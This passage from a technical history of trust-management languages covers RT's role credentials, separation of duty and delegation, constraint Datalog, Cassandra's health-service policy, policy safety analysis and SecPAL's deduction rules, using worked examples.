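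| 2 | StateU in `epub.university`, Alice in `eorg.preferred` |
| 3 | Alice in `epub.student`, Alice in `epub.preferred` |
| 4 | Alice in `epub.discount` |

Round 1 only reads off the three member credentials, and round 2 applies two inclusions. The linked role comes into play in round 3. Its rule is

```
member(epub, student, Z) :-
    member(epub, university, X), member(X, stuID, Z).
```

and with StateU for X and Alice for Z, both conditions are now among the facts. Another inclusion makes Alice a preferred customer of EPub in the same round, and the intersection then gives her the discount.

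No credential mentions both EPub and StateU. The university signed an ordinary student ID, which Alice can use at any other shop, and if the board accredits a new university, its students qualify without any change at EPub. But EPub depends heavily on the board. If the board accredits a diploma mill, the mill can make anyone count as a student at EPub, leaving the second condition, preferred status, as the only check on who gets a discount.

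### Why every credential is a safe rule without negation

Li and colleagues' main design constraint was that every credential had to translate into a safe Datalog rule without negation. Organisations with no common authority have to agree on what a credential means, and Datalog, as a subset of first-order logic, fixes that meaning. Safety keeps the set of conclusions finite. They excluded negation because hardly anyone in a coalition of independent organisations has complete information. EPub can prove that Alice is a student with one chain of credentials, but to prove that she isn't, it would need to know about every student credential in existence.

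This restriction ruled out features that RT's designers wanted. They could not forbid a user from activating two particular roles at the same time, make a permission depend on what the user did earlier, or cover a directory tree of unlimited depth. To cover such trees, *RT*, Li and Mitchell's overview of the framework, replaces plain Datalog with a version that allows constraints on values.

Revocation stayed outside the logic, as in Binder. *RTML*, by Li, Mitchell and colleagues, describes an XML format for RT credentials in which each credential can have an end date and a lifetime. A credential with a seven-day lifetime expires a week after it is issued, unless the receiver checks a newer revocation list and finds that the credential is still valid. The seven days then run from the date of that list. This resembles DeTreville's freshness condition, except that the issuer sets the limit,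 though a receiver can insist on a stricter one.

### How much work an engine may have to do

For RT0 and RT1, the version with parameters, Li and colleagues prove that an engine can compute every membership implied by a set of credentials in time

$$O(M N^{v+2}).$$

Here $M$ is the total size of the credentials and $v$ is the largest number of variables in any one of them. If there are $N_0$ credentials and role names take at most $p$ parameters, $N$ is the larger of $N_0$ and $pN_0$. The 2 in the exponent comes from the translation, which adds at most two variables, Z and X, to each rule. Each variable can take at most $N$ values, so replacing variables with constants turns one rule into at most $N^{v+2}$ variable-free rules. An engine can evaluate these rules in time linear in their total size.

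In the EPub example, $N = 8$ and $v = 0$. The eight credentials contain 32 names, and taking $M = 32$ gives 32 × 8² = 2,048 steps, up to a constant factor. The actual work is much smaller because Z can only be Alice or StateU, the two principals that appear in member credentials, and X can only be one of the five issuers. The linked role therefore produces 10 variable-free rules. The other three inclusions and the intersection produce two each, and the member credentials add three facts. Eight of these 21 rules and facts yield a membership.

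The bound grows quickly with the number of variables. For a thousand credentials with two variables and one parameter per role, $N^{v+2}$ is 10¹². An engine that starts from a particular request and ignores unrelated credentials should rarely come near this bound. A service can also leave the search to the requester, as in Binder, and then check the finished proof in linear time.

### Parameters and groups of objects

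RT0 would need a separate role for the manager of each employee. RT1 lets role names take parameters, so a company called Alpha can write one credential that allows every employee's manager to evaluate that employee:

```
alpha.evaluatorOf(?y) <- alpha.managerOf(?y)
```

RT marks variables with a question mark, as Soutei did later, and can limit a variable to a range of values. For example, a university that wants to honour the graduates of its first four years can define `foundingAlumni` through `diploma(?, ?year:[1955..1958])`, where the lone question mark matches any degree.

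Another of Alpha's policies gives employees a pay raise if someone authorized to evaluate them reports good performance. The evaluator must be authorized for this particular employee, and RT1 has a keyword, `this`, for the principal whose membership is in question:

```
alpha.payRaise <- alpha.evaluatorOf(this).goodPerformance
```

In Datalog it becomes

```
member(alpha, payRaise, Z) :-
    member(alpha, evaluatorOf, Z, X), member(X, goodPerformance, Z).
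```

The repeated Z ties the evaluator to the employee, much as the variable for the boss did in Binder's approval policy.

RT2 does for objects what roles do for people. An *o-set* is a named set of files, access modes or other things that are not principals, and it has the same kinds of definition as a role. Alpha can then let each project team read its own project's documents:

```
alpha.fileAc(read, ?f:alpha.documents(?proj)) <- alpha.team(?proj)
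```

If Bob is on the team for `proj1` and `fileA` is one of its documents, Bob may read `fileA`. The credential is safe even though `?f` occurs only on the left, because the translation turns the restriction to `alpha.documents(?proj)` into a condition in the rule's body, so `?f` can only stand for files that somebody has listed. The time bound has the same form as before.

### Requiring two people instead of forbidding two roles

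D1LP could not enforce a policy requiring both an accountant and a manager if one person held both jobs. Such policies follow the principle of *separation of duty*, which requires at least two people for a sensitive task so that no one can commit fraud alone. Role-based systems within one company often enforce it by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. Checking that rule requires complete membership lists, and across organisations a dishonest manager could pass the check by withholding the credential that makes her an accountant.

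RTT lets one person hold two roles but can require a second person to take part before the authority can be used. It introduces *manifold roles*, whose members are sets of principals who hold authority jointly. Two operators build these roles by taking one set from each of two roles and forming the union, counting a single principal as a set of one. The ⊙ operator allows the two sets to overlap, while ⊗ requires them to have no members in common.

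In a small organisation, SOrg, every purchase order needs one person to submit it and another to approve it:

```
sorg.employee <- sorg.manager
sorg.approve  <- sorg.manager
sorg.submit   <- sorg.employee
sorg.place    <- sorg.submit ⊗ sorg.approve
```

Alice and Bob are both managers and therefore both employees. Either can submit an order for the other to approve. If Alice submits and approves the same order, the two sets are {Alice} and {Alice}, and ⊗ rejects the combination.

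Li and Mitchell's bank example uses both operators. A transaction needs a manager, two different cashiers and an auditor who is none of the others, but a manager who is also a cashier may count as one of the two cashiers:

```
fb.approval    <- fb.auditor ⊗ fb.mgrCashiers
fb.mgrCashiers <- fb.manager ⊙ fb.twoCashiers
fb.twoCashiers <- fb.cashier ⊗ fb.cashier
```

Suppose Alice is a manager and a cashier, Bob is a cashier and an auditor, and Carol is a cashier. Alice and Carol can be the two cashiers, with Alice also acting as the manager and Bob as the auditor, so three people are enough. When Carol is away, Alice and Bob can still be the two cashiers, but then Bob can't be the auditor, and the bank needs someone else to audit.

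Like Soutei's `neq`, the test for overlap is a mild form of negation that leaves the language monotonic. SecPAL, a later language, handles such policies with negated queries. Each manifold role has a declared maximum size, and if the largest is $t$, the time bound rises to $O(MN^{v+2t})$. The bank's approval role has a maximum size of four, which puts $N^8$ into the formula even without variables.

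A more practical weakness is that principals in RT are usually keys, so a cashier with two keys could act as both cashiers. People hold more than one key for ordinary reasons, such as when an old key and its replacement overlap for a few weeks. RTML therefore adds *identity roles*. The bank gives each employee one number and certifies all of that person's keys under it. Two keys then count as belonging to different people only if both have a number and the numbers differ, so a missing certificate blocks the transaction. Li and colleagues leave it to the organisation to establish who holds which key.

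### Passing a role to a session and onwards

An administrator often logs in as an ordinary user for ordinary work, and someone standing in for an absent manager wants to use the manager's authority only for the manager's business. Earlier trust management systems had no direct way to choose which role's rights to use, since each request drew on all the rights of whoever made it. A user's session may also start a process that calls another process on a different machine, and each has to act for the user in the chosen role.

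In RTD, Alice can sign a credential that passes "Alice as `s.user`" to a process, which can sign a similar credential for the next one. The engine records the result as `forRole(B, D, R)`, meaning that B is acting for D in D's role R. If `b1` passes such a capacity on to `b2`, the translation is simply

```
forRole(b2, d, r) :- forRole(b1, d, r).
```

A principal can also pass on all of one person's roles, or everything it holds.

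One example adapts a scenario from an older access-control logic. A server S deletes a file only if the request comes from an approved workstation and on behalf of a registered user, so its policy is `s.del(fileA) <- s.user ⊗ s.goodWS`. Alice logs in at workstation `ws1`, and the following delegations accompany her request:

| From | To | Role passed on |
|---|---|---|
| `ws1` | its operating system | `ws1` as `s.goodWS` |
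| operating system | Alice's process | `ws1` as `s.goodWS` |
| Alice | her process | Alice as `s.user` |
| Alice's process | a secure channel to the server | both |
| secure channel | the request to delete the file | both |

The last line treats the request as a dummy principal at the end of the chain. The engine derives that the request acts for `ws1` as an approved workstation and for Alice as a user. The ⊗ operator combines these two roles, and the server deletes the file.

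Acting in a role is weaker than belonging to it, because the translation of a linked role requires the intermediate principal to be a member in its own right. If StateU lets a mail server act in its `epub.university` role, the server can use whatever EPub offers to universities, but EPub will ignore any student IDs the server signs.

RTD does not limit how far a process may pass a role on. The engine tracks the person who started the chain but not the steps in between. Li and colleagues rely on audits of that information to discourage misuse, and they expect these delegations to be short-lived. The same problem arose again in 2025, when AI agents began to act in their users' roles.

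### Finding the credentials

Alice's discount was easy to derive because all eight credentials were in one place. Li and Mitchell show what can go wrong otherwise, using a variant of the example in which EOrg gives preferred status to students:

| No. | Credential | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `eorg.preferred <- eorg.university.student` | EOrg prefers students of any university it recognises |
| 2 | `eorg.university <- abu.accredited` | EOrg recognises every university the board has accredited |
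| 3 | `abu.accredited <- stateU` | the board has accredited StateU |
| 4 | `stateU.student <- alice` | Alice studies at StateU |

Suppose EOrg stores credential 1, Alice stores credential 4, and the accrediting board stores credentials 2 and 3. A service learns from credential 1 that it needs to know which universities EOrg recognises, but EOrg can't tell it, because the board has credential 2. The service learns from credential 4 that Alice studies at StateU, but StateU has no record of its own accreditation. The proof exists, but a search from either end gets stuck before it reaches the credentials in the middle. If universities stored the student credentials instead, the service might have to ask every accredited university whether Alice studies there.

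RT0's search algorithms treat credentials as links in a graph of principals and roles. They search from both ends, and when they run out of credentials, they request more from a principal they have reached and continue. Gunter and Jim's verifier also requested certificates as it needed them, but RT0 adds rules about who must store which credentials.

Each role name has a *storage type*, which determines who must store the credentials that define it. In the example, the issuer must store those that define `preferred` and `university`, and the subject must store those that define `accredited` and `student`. EOrg therefore holds credentials 1 and 2, StateU holds 3 and Alice holds 4. The search from EOrg establishes that a student of some university accredited by the board is needed. The search from Alice leads to StateU, which supplies credential 3, and this connects the two searches without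 the service having to contact any other student or university. If all credentials follow the typing rules, the search can find every chain that exists. *SAFE* (2015) notes that most earlier work on trust management had assumed that the service already had the credentials it needed.

Where credentials are stored also affects whether a service can infer anything from a missing one. *Nonmonotonic Trust Management for P2P Applications* extends RT0 with a form of negation for virtual communities, but its search procedure covers only roles whose members a service can trace from the issuer. If people keep their own membership credentials, a service that finds no credential for someone cannot conclude that the person is not a member.

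Alice may not want to show her credentials to every service that requests them. Alongside RT, Li and colleagues were developing a negotiation protocol in which two parties reveal credentials step by step, under policies that protect each credential like any other resource.

### Agreeing on what a role name means

The expression `epub.university.stuID` works only if all universities use `stuID` for the same purpose. If one university also issued a `stuID` to people attending a single evening lecture, EPub would give them a discount it never intended, and no engine would detect the error.

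RT credentials therefore refer to published vocabularies, which Li and colleagues call *application domain specification documents*. Such a document declares role names and their parameter types, and it should explain in ordinary language when to issue a credential. Li and Mitchell compare it to a C header file, which declares names for other files to use. They suggest identifying each document by its web address and a cryptographic hash of its contents. An accrediting board might publish the vocabulary for student IDs, and StateU could adopt it while remaining the only authority on who StateU's students are. The designers did not want one vocabulary for everyone, so a university can issue IDs under several.

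Software can check that a diploma credential has a degree and a year, but the university decides whether to follow the written conditions.

Vocabularies also have to change after people start using them. In an example from RTML, a firewall's administrator defines a permission to connect to a host, and others delegate it further. The administrator later wants the permission to specify a port too. Under the 2002 design, everyone who had delegated the old permission would have to sign a new delegation. RTML lets the administrator declare the new permission a narrower version of the old one, so existing delegations cover it.

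The designers tried RT0 in two demonstration programs, a file-sharing service called U-STOR-IT and a shared calendar called August. Users of August could define their friends to include their family members' friends. They set such policies in dialog boxes, and the program translated them into RT. The RT0 engine was less than 40 kilobytes, compared with several megabytes for XSB, a general logic-programming system that Li had used for Delegation Logic. But both programs often needed policies that RT0 could not fully express, and the programmers handled the rest in an improvised layer on top. Those needs led to the larger languages, but when Li and Mitchell wrote their overview, the RT1 engine was still unfinished and the first version of RTML left out RT2 and RTD.

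## 2003–2009: Constraints, changing state and policy analysis

RT1 can require a diploma from the years 1955 to 1958, because some university has issued a diploma with a particular year on it, but it cannot give Bob permission to connect to every port from 1024 to 2048. The body of such a credential would not list the ports, so the Datalog rule would not be safe. An administrator could write 1,025 separate facts instead, one for each port, but could not do the same for "every file under /pub", because people keep adding files.

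### Conditions instead of constants

In 2003 Li and Mitchell, in *Datalog with Constraints*, proposed letting a fact carry conditions on its variables, so that one fact covers a whole range of values. Suppose A lets B connect to machines in Stanford's domain on port 80 from day 1 to day 30, and also lets B pass on any part of this permission:

```
connect(a, b, H, P, T) :-
    H in stanford.edu, P = 80, T in [1, 30].
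connect(a, X, H, P, T) :-
    connect(b, X, H, P, T),
    H in stanford.edu, P = 80, T in [1, 30].
```

B then gives D access to the computer science machines, on any port, from day 10 to day 40:

```
connect(b, d, H, P, T) :- H in cs.stanford.edu, T in [10, 40].
```

The engine merges these conditions with the ones in A's second rule and derives

```
connect(a, d, H, P, T) :-
    H in cs.stanford.edu, P = 80, T in [10, 30].
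```

B tried to delegate more ports and more days than it had, but D gets only the overlap. This is attenuation, and it needs no special mechanism.

Each step is now harder because the engine has to merge conditions, remove any variable that the rule's head doesn't mention, and check whether the result is new. Removing a variable means working out when a suitable value exists. For whole numbers, "there is an X above 5 and below Y" becomes "Y is above 6". The engine stops when every fact it derives already follows from an earlier one, but whether that happens depends on which conditions the language allows. Li and Mitchell note that constraint Datalog with addition and comparison of whole numbers can express any computable function, so evaluation may run forever.

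Combinations can be treacherous too. Becker, Fournet and Gordon, in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, the 2007 paper on SecPAL, warn that classes of constraints that are tractable alone can become undecidable when mixed. A small program shows how this can happen:

```
n(0).
n(Y) :- n(X), Y = -X.
n(Y) :- n(X), Y = 1 - X.
```

Without the last rule, the engine finds only 0. Without the middle rule, it finds 0 and 1 and stops, because subtracting from 1 twice gives back the original number. With both rules, it finds 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3 and never stops. Negating X and then subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − (−X) = X + 1, so the two rules together can count. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so if a language allows such rules, no engine can decide for every policy whether a permission follows.

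Li and Mitchell prove, however, that any combination of tractable classes stays tractable if each class has its own type of value. The Stanford example combines host names, ports and dates safely because no condition relates a port to a date. The two operations in the counting program cause trouble because they act on the same numbers.

### What RTC allows

Li and Mitchell require evaluation time to be polynomial in the size of the whole program, provided that no single rule gets too big. Database researchers usually measure how evaluation time grows with the data while the rules stay fixed, but that measure doesn't suit trust management, where every delegation is a rule and so the number of rules grows with the policy.

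RTC, the constraint version of RT1, meets this requirement by allowing only single-variable conditions and equality between variables. Directory trees are the easiest case. If two conditions have the form "X lies under this directory", either they contradict each other or one implies the other, so merging them never creates a new condition. Merging ranges can create new conditions, since "at least 5" and "at most 10" become "5 to 10". But a policy contains finitely many endpoints, and every merged range is made up of the pieces formed by cutting the number line at those endpoints. The number of pieces grows only in proportion to the size of the policy.

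Restricting each condition to one variable does not keep the number of derived facts small for every kind of value. When the values are sets and the conditions have the form "X is a subset of this set", Li and Mitchell construct a program of $n^2$ rules whose least fixed point contains $n^n$ facts, so for $n = 10$, a hundred rules produce ten billion facts.

Li and Mitchell also used constraint Datalog to examine KeyNote, whose conditions may multiply whole numbers and raise them to powers. Checking one request against a KeyNote policy takes only arithmetic, but no algorithm can compute the set of all requests that a policy authorizes, or even decide in every case whether a single assertion authorizes anything. They had never seen a policy that needed so much arithmetic, and they considered being unable to analyze policies this way a significant disadvantage.

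Some other languages had defects in their basic evaluation. According to Becker and colleagues, the evaluation algorithm for XrML, an XML language for licences to use digital content, is not guaranteed to terminate, so a monitor might never answer. The algorithm for SPKI/SDSI is incomplete, so it can miss a proof and refuse a request that the certificates justify, and the user may find it hard to learn why. Becker and colleagues suspected that no complete algorithm exists, because SPKI's tags have a complex structure.

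### Cassandra and the English health service

Li and Mitchell expected conditions on one variable to cover most policies, since permissions seldom compare two unknown values. Becker and Sewell's case study in *Cassandra* (2004) soon tested this expectation on a much larger policy. The paper describes a trust management system based on constraint Datalog, in which the parties choose the class of constraints but must all choose the same one. For the case study, Becker and Sewell wrote an access policy for the national electronic health record system that England's National Health Service was then procuring, working mainly from a 570-page specification for potential suppliers.

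The policy has 310 rules, 58 roles and 10 actions:

| Part of the system | Roles | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| National index showing where each patient's record is | 4 | 17 |
| Services holding the shared records | 18 | 98 |
| A model hospital | 31 | 168 |
| An authority that registers staff and organisations | 5 | 27 |

One rule allows a clinician's registration only for dates within her hospital's registration period. RTC cannot express this comparison between two pairs of dates, all of them unknown when the policy author writes the rule.

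Cassandra can include such comparisons because it restricts constraints differently. Becker and Sewell require them to be *constraint compact*, meaning that any infinite set of constraints that uses finitely many variables and constants has a finite subset that covers all the rest. This guarantees that the engine eventually runs out of new facts. The health policy also needs set operations and functions, such as one that returns the author of a record item, and these would break the guarantee. Before the policy runs, an analysis therefore checks that every variable in a function call or set expression will have a definite value by the time the engine must eliminate it. SecPAL later applied the same idea to all constraints. Becker and Mackay (2011) used a related distinction, between a predicate's input and output arguments, to loosen Datalog's safety condition.

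The finished policy was rather different from the examples in the research literature. None of its 310 rules enforces separation of duty, for which RTT had introduced special operators. Ordinary delegation, where someone passes on a role she holds, turned out to be less useful than *appointment*, where the appointer need not hold the role, as when a human resources manager who is not a clinician employs clinicians. Even appointment rarely took its textbook form. For example, patients may name at most three agents to act for them, and they can consent to treatment only after a clinician has asked, which prevents them from flooding the system with unsolicited consents.

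The policy also needs negation. A patient may hide parts of his record, such as everything about an old liver problem, from all clinicians except his family doctor. Another clinician can read an item only if the number of matching denials is zero. If the system loses the only matching denial, the count drops to zero and the clinician can read the item, as with Bob's missing suspension. Becker and Sewell limit this risk by allowing the policy to count only over predicates evaluated on the local server, because a remote server may withhold answers. A surgeon in an emergency can override a denial, and the hospital's privacy officer investigates afterwards.

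Becker and Sewell wrote the policy themselves, so the study is good evidence of what Cassandra can express but offers little evidence about whether hospital staff could maintain the rules. The performance results are also preliminary. The prototype answered the most complex requests in a fraction of a second, but they tested it with at most 10,000 patients, while a single record service might hold a million records. The prototype also simulated the network and left out signatures. They were still optimistic about performance because recursion in the policy was very shallow and nearly all variables received definite values early.

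### Requests that change the policy

Only 28 of the 310 rules permit actions on records or other resources. Another 220 determine when people may enter a role and when they leave it, so the policy depends heavily on what has already happened.

In Cassandra, a user who qualifies for a role must also activate it. The service then adds a fact, `hasActivated(user, role)`, to its own policy, and other rules can refer to this fact. Deactivation removes it and can also remove further facts. Two of Becker and Sewell's rules, with names shortened, let a manager M appoint an employee E:

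```
canActivate(E, employee(M))   :- hasActivated(M, appoint(E)).
isDeactivated(E, employee(M)) :- isDeactivated(M, appoint(E)).
```

When M gives up the role `appoint(E)`, the second rule ends E's job as well. In one of their health scenarios, a doctor registers Carol as the agent of her husband, a patient in a coma. After he wakes up, he tries to cancel the registration but can't, because he didn't make it. The doctor cancels it for him, and if Carol is using the record service as his agent at that moment, her role ends immediately.

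Binder had no comparable way to dismiss John. Cassandra can delete facts at once because they are all on one server. Its cascades do not reach other servers. Extending them that far would require a reliable way to notify everyone affected.

Role activation still gives Cassandra only a limited record of past events, because permitting an ordinary action does not change the policy. To limit a customer to two plays, DeTreville's film distributor would have to treat each play as a role activation and count the activations, much as the health policy counts a patient's agents, or have the program around the policy record the plays.

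Becker and Nanz (2007), in *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies*, criticized existing languages for leaving such updates hard-coded in the monitor. In their logic, a policy specifies both when to grant a request and which facts to add or remove afterwards. One of Becker and Nanz's examples is a company that executes a payment only after someone has initiated it and someone has authorized it. A policy of this kind, with a requirement that two managers take part, could look like this:

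| Request | Condition | Change if granted |
|---|---|---|
| A initiates payment P | A is a manager | add `initiated(A, P)` |
| B authorizes P | B is a manager, `initiated(A, P)`, B differs from A | add `authorized(B, P)` |
| C executes P | `initiated(A, P)`, `authorized(B, P)` | remove both facts |

The last change stops anyone from executing the payment twice on the same approval. It also means that a true fact may later become false, so the order of requests matters. Becker and Nanz define the meaning of their policies by translating them into Transaction Logic, a logic designed for updates.

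Once requests can change the policy, its author has to consider sequences of requests. Becker and Nanz provide an algorithm that works back from a target state and finds the shortest sequences that lead to it. For the payment policy, the target might be a state in which P has both an initiator and an authorizer. If the policy's author had left out the condition "B differs from A", the search could return a sequence in which Alice initiates the payment and then authorizes it herself.

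Becker's *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* (2009) extended this approach with negation and with updates that add or remove many facts at once. It presented two methods for analysing such policies, one based on AI planning, for finite domains, and one based on automated theorem proving.

### The safety question of 1976

This kind of search follows changes made through one monitor. In trust management, other people also sign and withdraw credentials that the monitor's owner doesn't control. EPub's discounts depend on an accrediting board, so EPub may want to know who could ever get a discount, whatever the board and the universities do.

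Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had studied a similar question in 1976, for a model with a single table of rights. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user, each column for an object, and each cell holds the subject's rights to that object. A command checks whether certain rights are in the table and then adds or deletes rights, subjects or objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. The *safety* question is whether some sequence of commands can give a right to a subject who should not have it.

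They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands. Commands can make the table imitate a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, by adding new subjects to extend its tape. They can be written so that a right leaks exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for safety would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The question is decidable if every command performs just one operation. Deciding it then takes polynomial time for a fixed set of commands, but is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input.

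### The smallest and largest policies

Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, asked what could happen as an RT policy changes and were somewhat surprised to find that the main questions are decidable. They attribute this to the fixed forms of RT's credentials. A change to an RT policy adds or removes a statement in one of four known forms, whereas a command in the 1976 model can be almost any small program.

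Winsborough (2003), in *Specification and Analysis of Attribute-based Authorization Policy*, gives a compact example. With some names changed, it concerns an administrator who gives access to all managers and to any employee with whom a manager shares it. The personnel office decides who is an employee or manager:

```
admin.access      <- office.manager
admin.access      <- office.manager.access ∩ office.employee
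office.employee   <- office.manager
office.employee   <- office.programmer
office.manager    <- alice
office.programmer <- bob
office.programmer <- carl
alice.access      <- bob
```

At present Alice and Bob have access and Carl does not. Analysing future states requires specifying which roles may change. In this example, nobody may add or remove statements that define `admin.access` or `office.employee`, and nobody may remove statements that define `office.manager`. The personnel office can therefore appoint more managers and hire or dismiss programmers, and Alice can stop sharing her access with Bob.

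These rules allow infinitely many future policies, but monotonicity lets an analyst answer many questions by checking just one of them. The *smallest* reachable policy is what remains after everyone has removed every statement they may remove. In the example, it consists of the first five lines, and only Alice has access. Every other reachable policy contains these five lines, and extra statements never remove a conclusion, so Alice has access in all of them.

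At the other extreme, everyone adds as much to the policy as they are allowed to. The resulting policy would be infinite, because the personnel office could appoint people whom no credential mentions yet. Li and colleagues simulate it with a finite program that puts everyone into each role open to additions and uses one dummy principal to represent all the people not yet mentioned. In the example, the dummy becomes a manager and so gets access, which means that anyone could get access. If someone lacks access even under this program, no reachable policy can grant it.

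| Question | Policy to check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could Eve ever get access? | largest | yes |
| Will Alice always have access? | smallest | yes |
| Will access stay limited to Alice and Bob? | largest | no |
| Could there be a time when nobody has access? | smallest | no |
| Could anyone be both a manager and a programmer? | largest | yes |

Both extremes are ordinary Datalog programs with at most two variables per rule. An engine can evaluate them in time proportional to the cube of the policy's size, for all four forms of credential.

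This shortcut would fail if the policy used negation. Removing a suspension could then give Bob access that he lacks under the full policy, so the largest policy would no longer give the most access.

In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman recommended deleting trusted people from the table before testing for a leak, since an owner can always give away her own files. Li and colleagues object that this also disables commands that depend on a trusted person's rights, even if an untrusted person could run them. The test could then miss a real leak. Li and colleagues' method keeps every statement and specifies separately which ones may change.

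### Who could get in without being an employee

The question about Eve is of limited use, because a company would have to name everyone who should never get in. It can't list everyone who may get in either, since it doesn't know whom it will hire. It can sensibly require that only employees ever have access. This is a question of *containment*, which means whether every member of one role is also a member of another in every reachable policy.

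In the example, the answer is yes. Access can come only from the first two lines. The second line requires employment directly, and the third line makes every manager an employee. If the personnel office were allowed to remove the third line, Alice could have access without being an employee, and the containment would fail.

Neither extreme policy can settle such questions in general. If outsiders can add members to both roles, then in the largest policy everybody is in both and the containment seems to hold. It fails somewhere in between, where somebody has added Eve to one role and not to the other. The difficulty depends on which forms of credential the policy uses:

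| Language | Credentials allowed | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| RT[ ] | member, inclusion | polynomial time |
| RT[∩] | also intersection | coNP-complete |
| RT[↞] | also linked roles, but no intersection | PSPACE-complete |
| RT[↞, ∩] | all four | decidable, in coNEXP |

Even in the polynomial case, two roles may include each other, and a simple rule could then prove each containment only after proving the other. Li and colleagues' program instead looks for cases where containment fails, and infers that containment holds if it finds none. This uses stratified negation, which is safe here because the analyst has the whole policy and the list of permitted changes.

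When a policy uses intersections, checking containment is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is always true, because an intersection acts as "and" and several credentials for the same role act as "or". A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

Linked roles allow chains of role names of any length, such as a university's department's students. Credentials act as rules for rewriting these chains, and the question is whether one pattern covers every chain that another produces. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory, but all known methods can take exponential time. For the full language, Li and colleagues prove that any failure shows up in some policy of at most exponential size. They leave open where the problem falls between PSPACE and coNEXP.

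These are worst cases, and the containments in the example have short proofs. Li and colleagues suggest running two approximate methods, one that never wrongly confirms a containment and one that never wrongly rejects it. When both give the same answer, it is correct. Policies confined to one organisation can also be hard to analyse. Jha, Li and colleagues found in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (2008) that security analysis for role-based access control is PSPACE-complete in general.

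A security officer could write down questions and the answers she will accept, such as "Can anyone ever be both a buyer and an accountant?" with the answer no. Whoever controls a restricted role then reruns the analysis before changing it and drops any change that produces a wrong answer. RT cannot forbid someone from holding both jobs, but the analysis can catch the conflict before anyone signs the credential, provided that the people who control the restricted roles run it. This kind of check returned in 2026 for revisions to AI agents' policies.

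## 2006–2010: SecPAL

RTC and Cassandra both keep evaluation finite by restricting the conditions a policy may use, and both require authors to write logical formulas. SecPAL, the Security Policy Assertion Language, was an attempt to let authors write policies in near-English sentences, with almost any condition they liked, and still guarantee that evaluation would finish.

Blair Dillaway and Brian LaMacchia designed SecPAL at Microsoft for computing grids, in which several organisations share machines and data. In *A Unified Approach to Trust, Delegation, and Authorization in Large-Scale Grids*, Dillaway (2006) wanted administrators to be able to read assertions as English and relate them to their own ideas about security. Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2006) defined the language formally in *SecPAL* and revised the definition for their 2007 conference paper. They regarded poor usability as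 a major reason earlier policy languages were little used.

### Alice, the cluster and the file server

Alice wants to search a dataset on a computing cluster. The data is on a file server run by someone else. The cluster may never have heard of Alice, and the cluster and the file server have no reason to trust each other. Alice sends the cluster her request along with three signed assertions:

```
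(1) STS says Alice is a researcher
(2) FileServer says Alice can read /project
(3) Alice says Cluster can read /project/data
        if currentTime() <= 07/09/2006
```

STS is a security token server, a service that vouches for users. The names stand for public keys. With the third assertion, Alice lets the cluster read one file for a limited time. The cluster's own policy has two assertions:

```
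(4) Cluster says STS can say0 x is a researcher
(5) Cluster says x can execute dbgrep if x is a researcher
```

The phrase `can say` expresses delegation, so the cluster accepts what STS says about who is a researcher. The 0 means STS may not delegate this authority further. Together, (1) and (4) imply that the cluster says Alice is a researcher, and (5) then lets her run the search program `dbgrep`.

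To fetch the data, the cluster forwards Alice's assertions to the file server, which has this policy:

```
(6) FileServer says x can say∞ y can read doc
        if x can read dir, doc within dir,
           markedConfidential(doc) ≠ Yes
```

Here `x`, `y`, `doc` and `dir` are variables. Anyone who can read a directory may let others read the non-confidential files in it. The ∞ means that those others may pass the permission on.

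If the cluster spreads the work over several machines, each of them needs access too. The cluster could sign an assertion for each machine, or the file server could issue an alias:

```
(7) FileServer says Node23 can act as Cluster
```

Everything the file server says about the cluster then also holds for Node23. Roles work the same way. In an example from the UK's National Health Service, a specialist trainee can act as a foundation trainee and a senior practitioner can act as a specialist trainee, so the senior practitioner has all the permissions of both.

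SecPAL conditions never name a speaker. In (6), the condition "x can read dir" means that the file server itself says x can read dir. In Binder, a service imports a statement through a rule whose condition quotes another key, and the engine treats this rule like any other. In SecPAL, one principal's statement can become another's only through `can say`, so the engine can recognise every delegation and limit it.

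Microsoft's *SecPAL v1.1 Now Available* (2007) described a new, more readable English grammar that changed only the text the software printed. Developers still built assertions from program objects or from XML, a markup format. Microsoft's *Parser for SecPAL simplified English grammar now available!* later announced a sample program that accepted policies typed in English.

### Three deduction rules

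Becker and colleagues define the meaning of SecPAL directly, through three deduction rules, and use Datalog only to evaluate it. Let $AC$ be the set of all assertions available to the engine, both local policy and imported tokens. The expression $AC, D \models A \text{ says } f$ means that the engine can derive "A says f" from $AC$. The flag $D$ is either 0 or ∞. If it is 0, the derivation must not use delegation anywhere.

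The rule (cond) applies an assertion. If A has issued "f if f₁, …, fₙ, c", and some way θ of replacing variables by constants makes all the conditions derivable and the constraint c true, then A says f with the same replacements:

$$\frac{(A \text{ says } f \text{ if } f_1,\dots,f_n,c) \in AC \qquad AC,D \models A \text{ says } f_i\theta \ \text{ for each } i \qquad c\theta \text{ is true}}{AC,D \models A \text{ says } f\theta}$$

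The result $f\theta$ must not contain any variables. The rule (can say) handles delegation. If A says that B can say f, and B does say f, then A says f:

$$\frac{AC,\infty \models A \text{ says } B \text{ can say}_D\, f \qquad AC,D \models B \text{ says } f}{AC,\infty \models A \text{ says } f}$$

The flag for B's statement comes from A's delegation. The rule (can act as) covers aliases, with $v$ standing for the rest of the sentence after its subject:

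$$\frac{AC,D \models A \text{ says } B \text{ can act as } C \qquad AC,D \models A \text{ says } C\ v}{AC,D \models A \text{ says } B\ v}$$

The file server can now derive the cluster's permission in four steps:

| Step | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | FileServer says Alice can read /project | (cond) with assertion 2 |
| b | FileServer says Alice can say∞ Cluster can read /project/data | (cond) with assertion 6 and step a; the file is in the directory and not confidential |
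| c | Alice says Cluster can read /project/data | (cond) with assertion 3; the date has not passed |
| d | FileServer says Cluster can read /project/data | (can say) with steps b and c |

Once Alice's date passes, step c fails and the cluster loses access, even though nobody has changed the server's policy. With assertion 7, applying the (can act as) rule once to step d would also give Node23 access.

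### Why almost any constraint is safe

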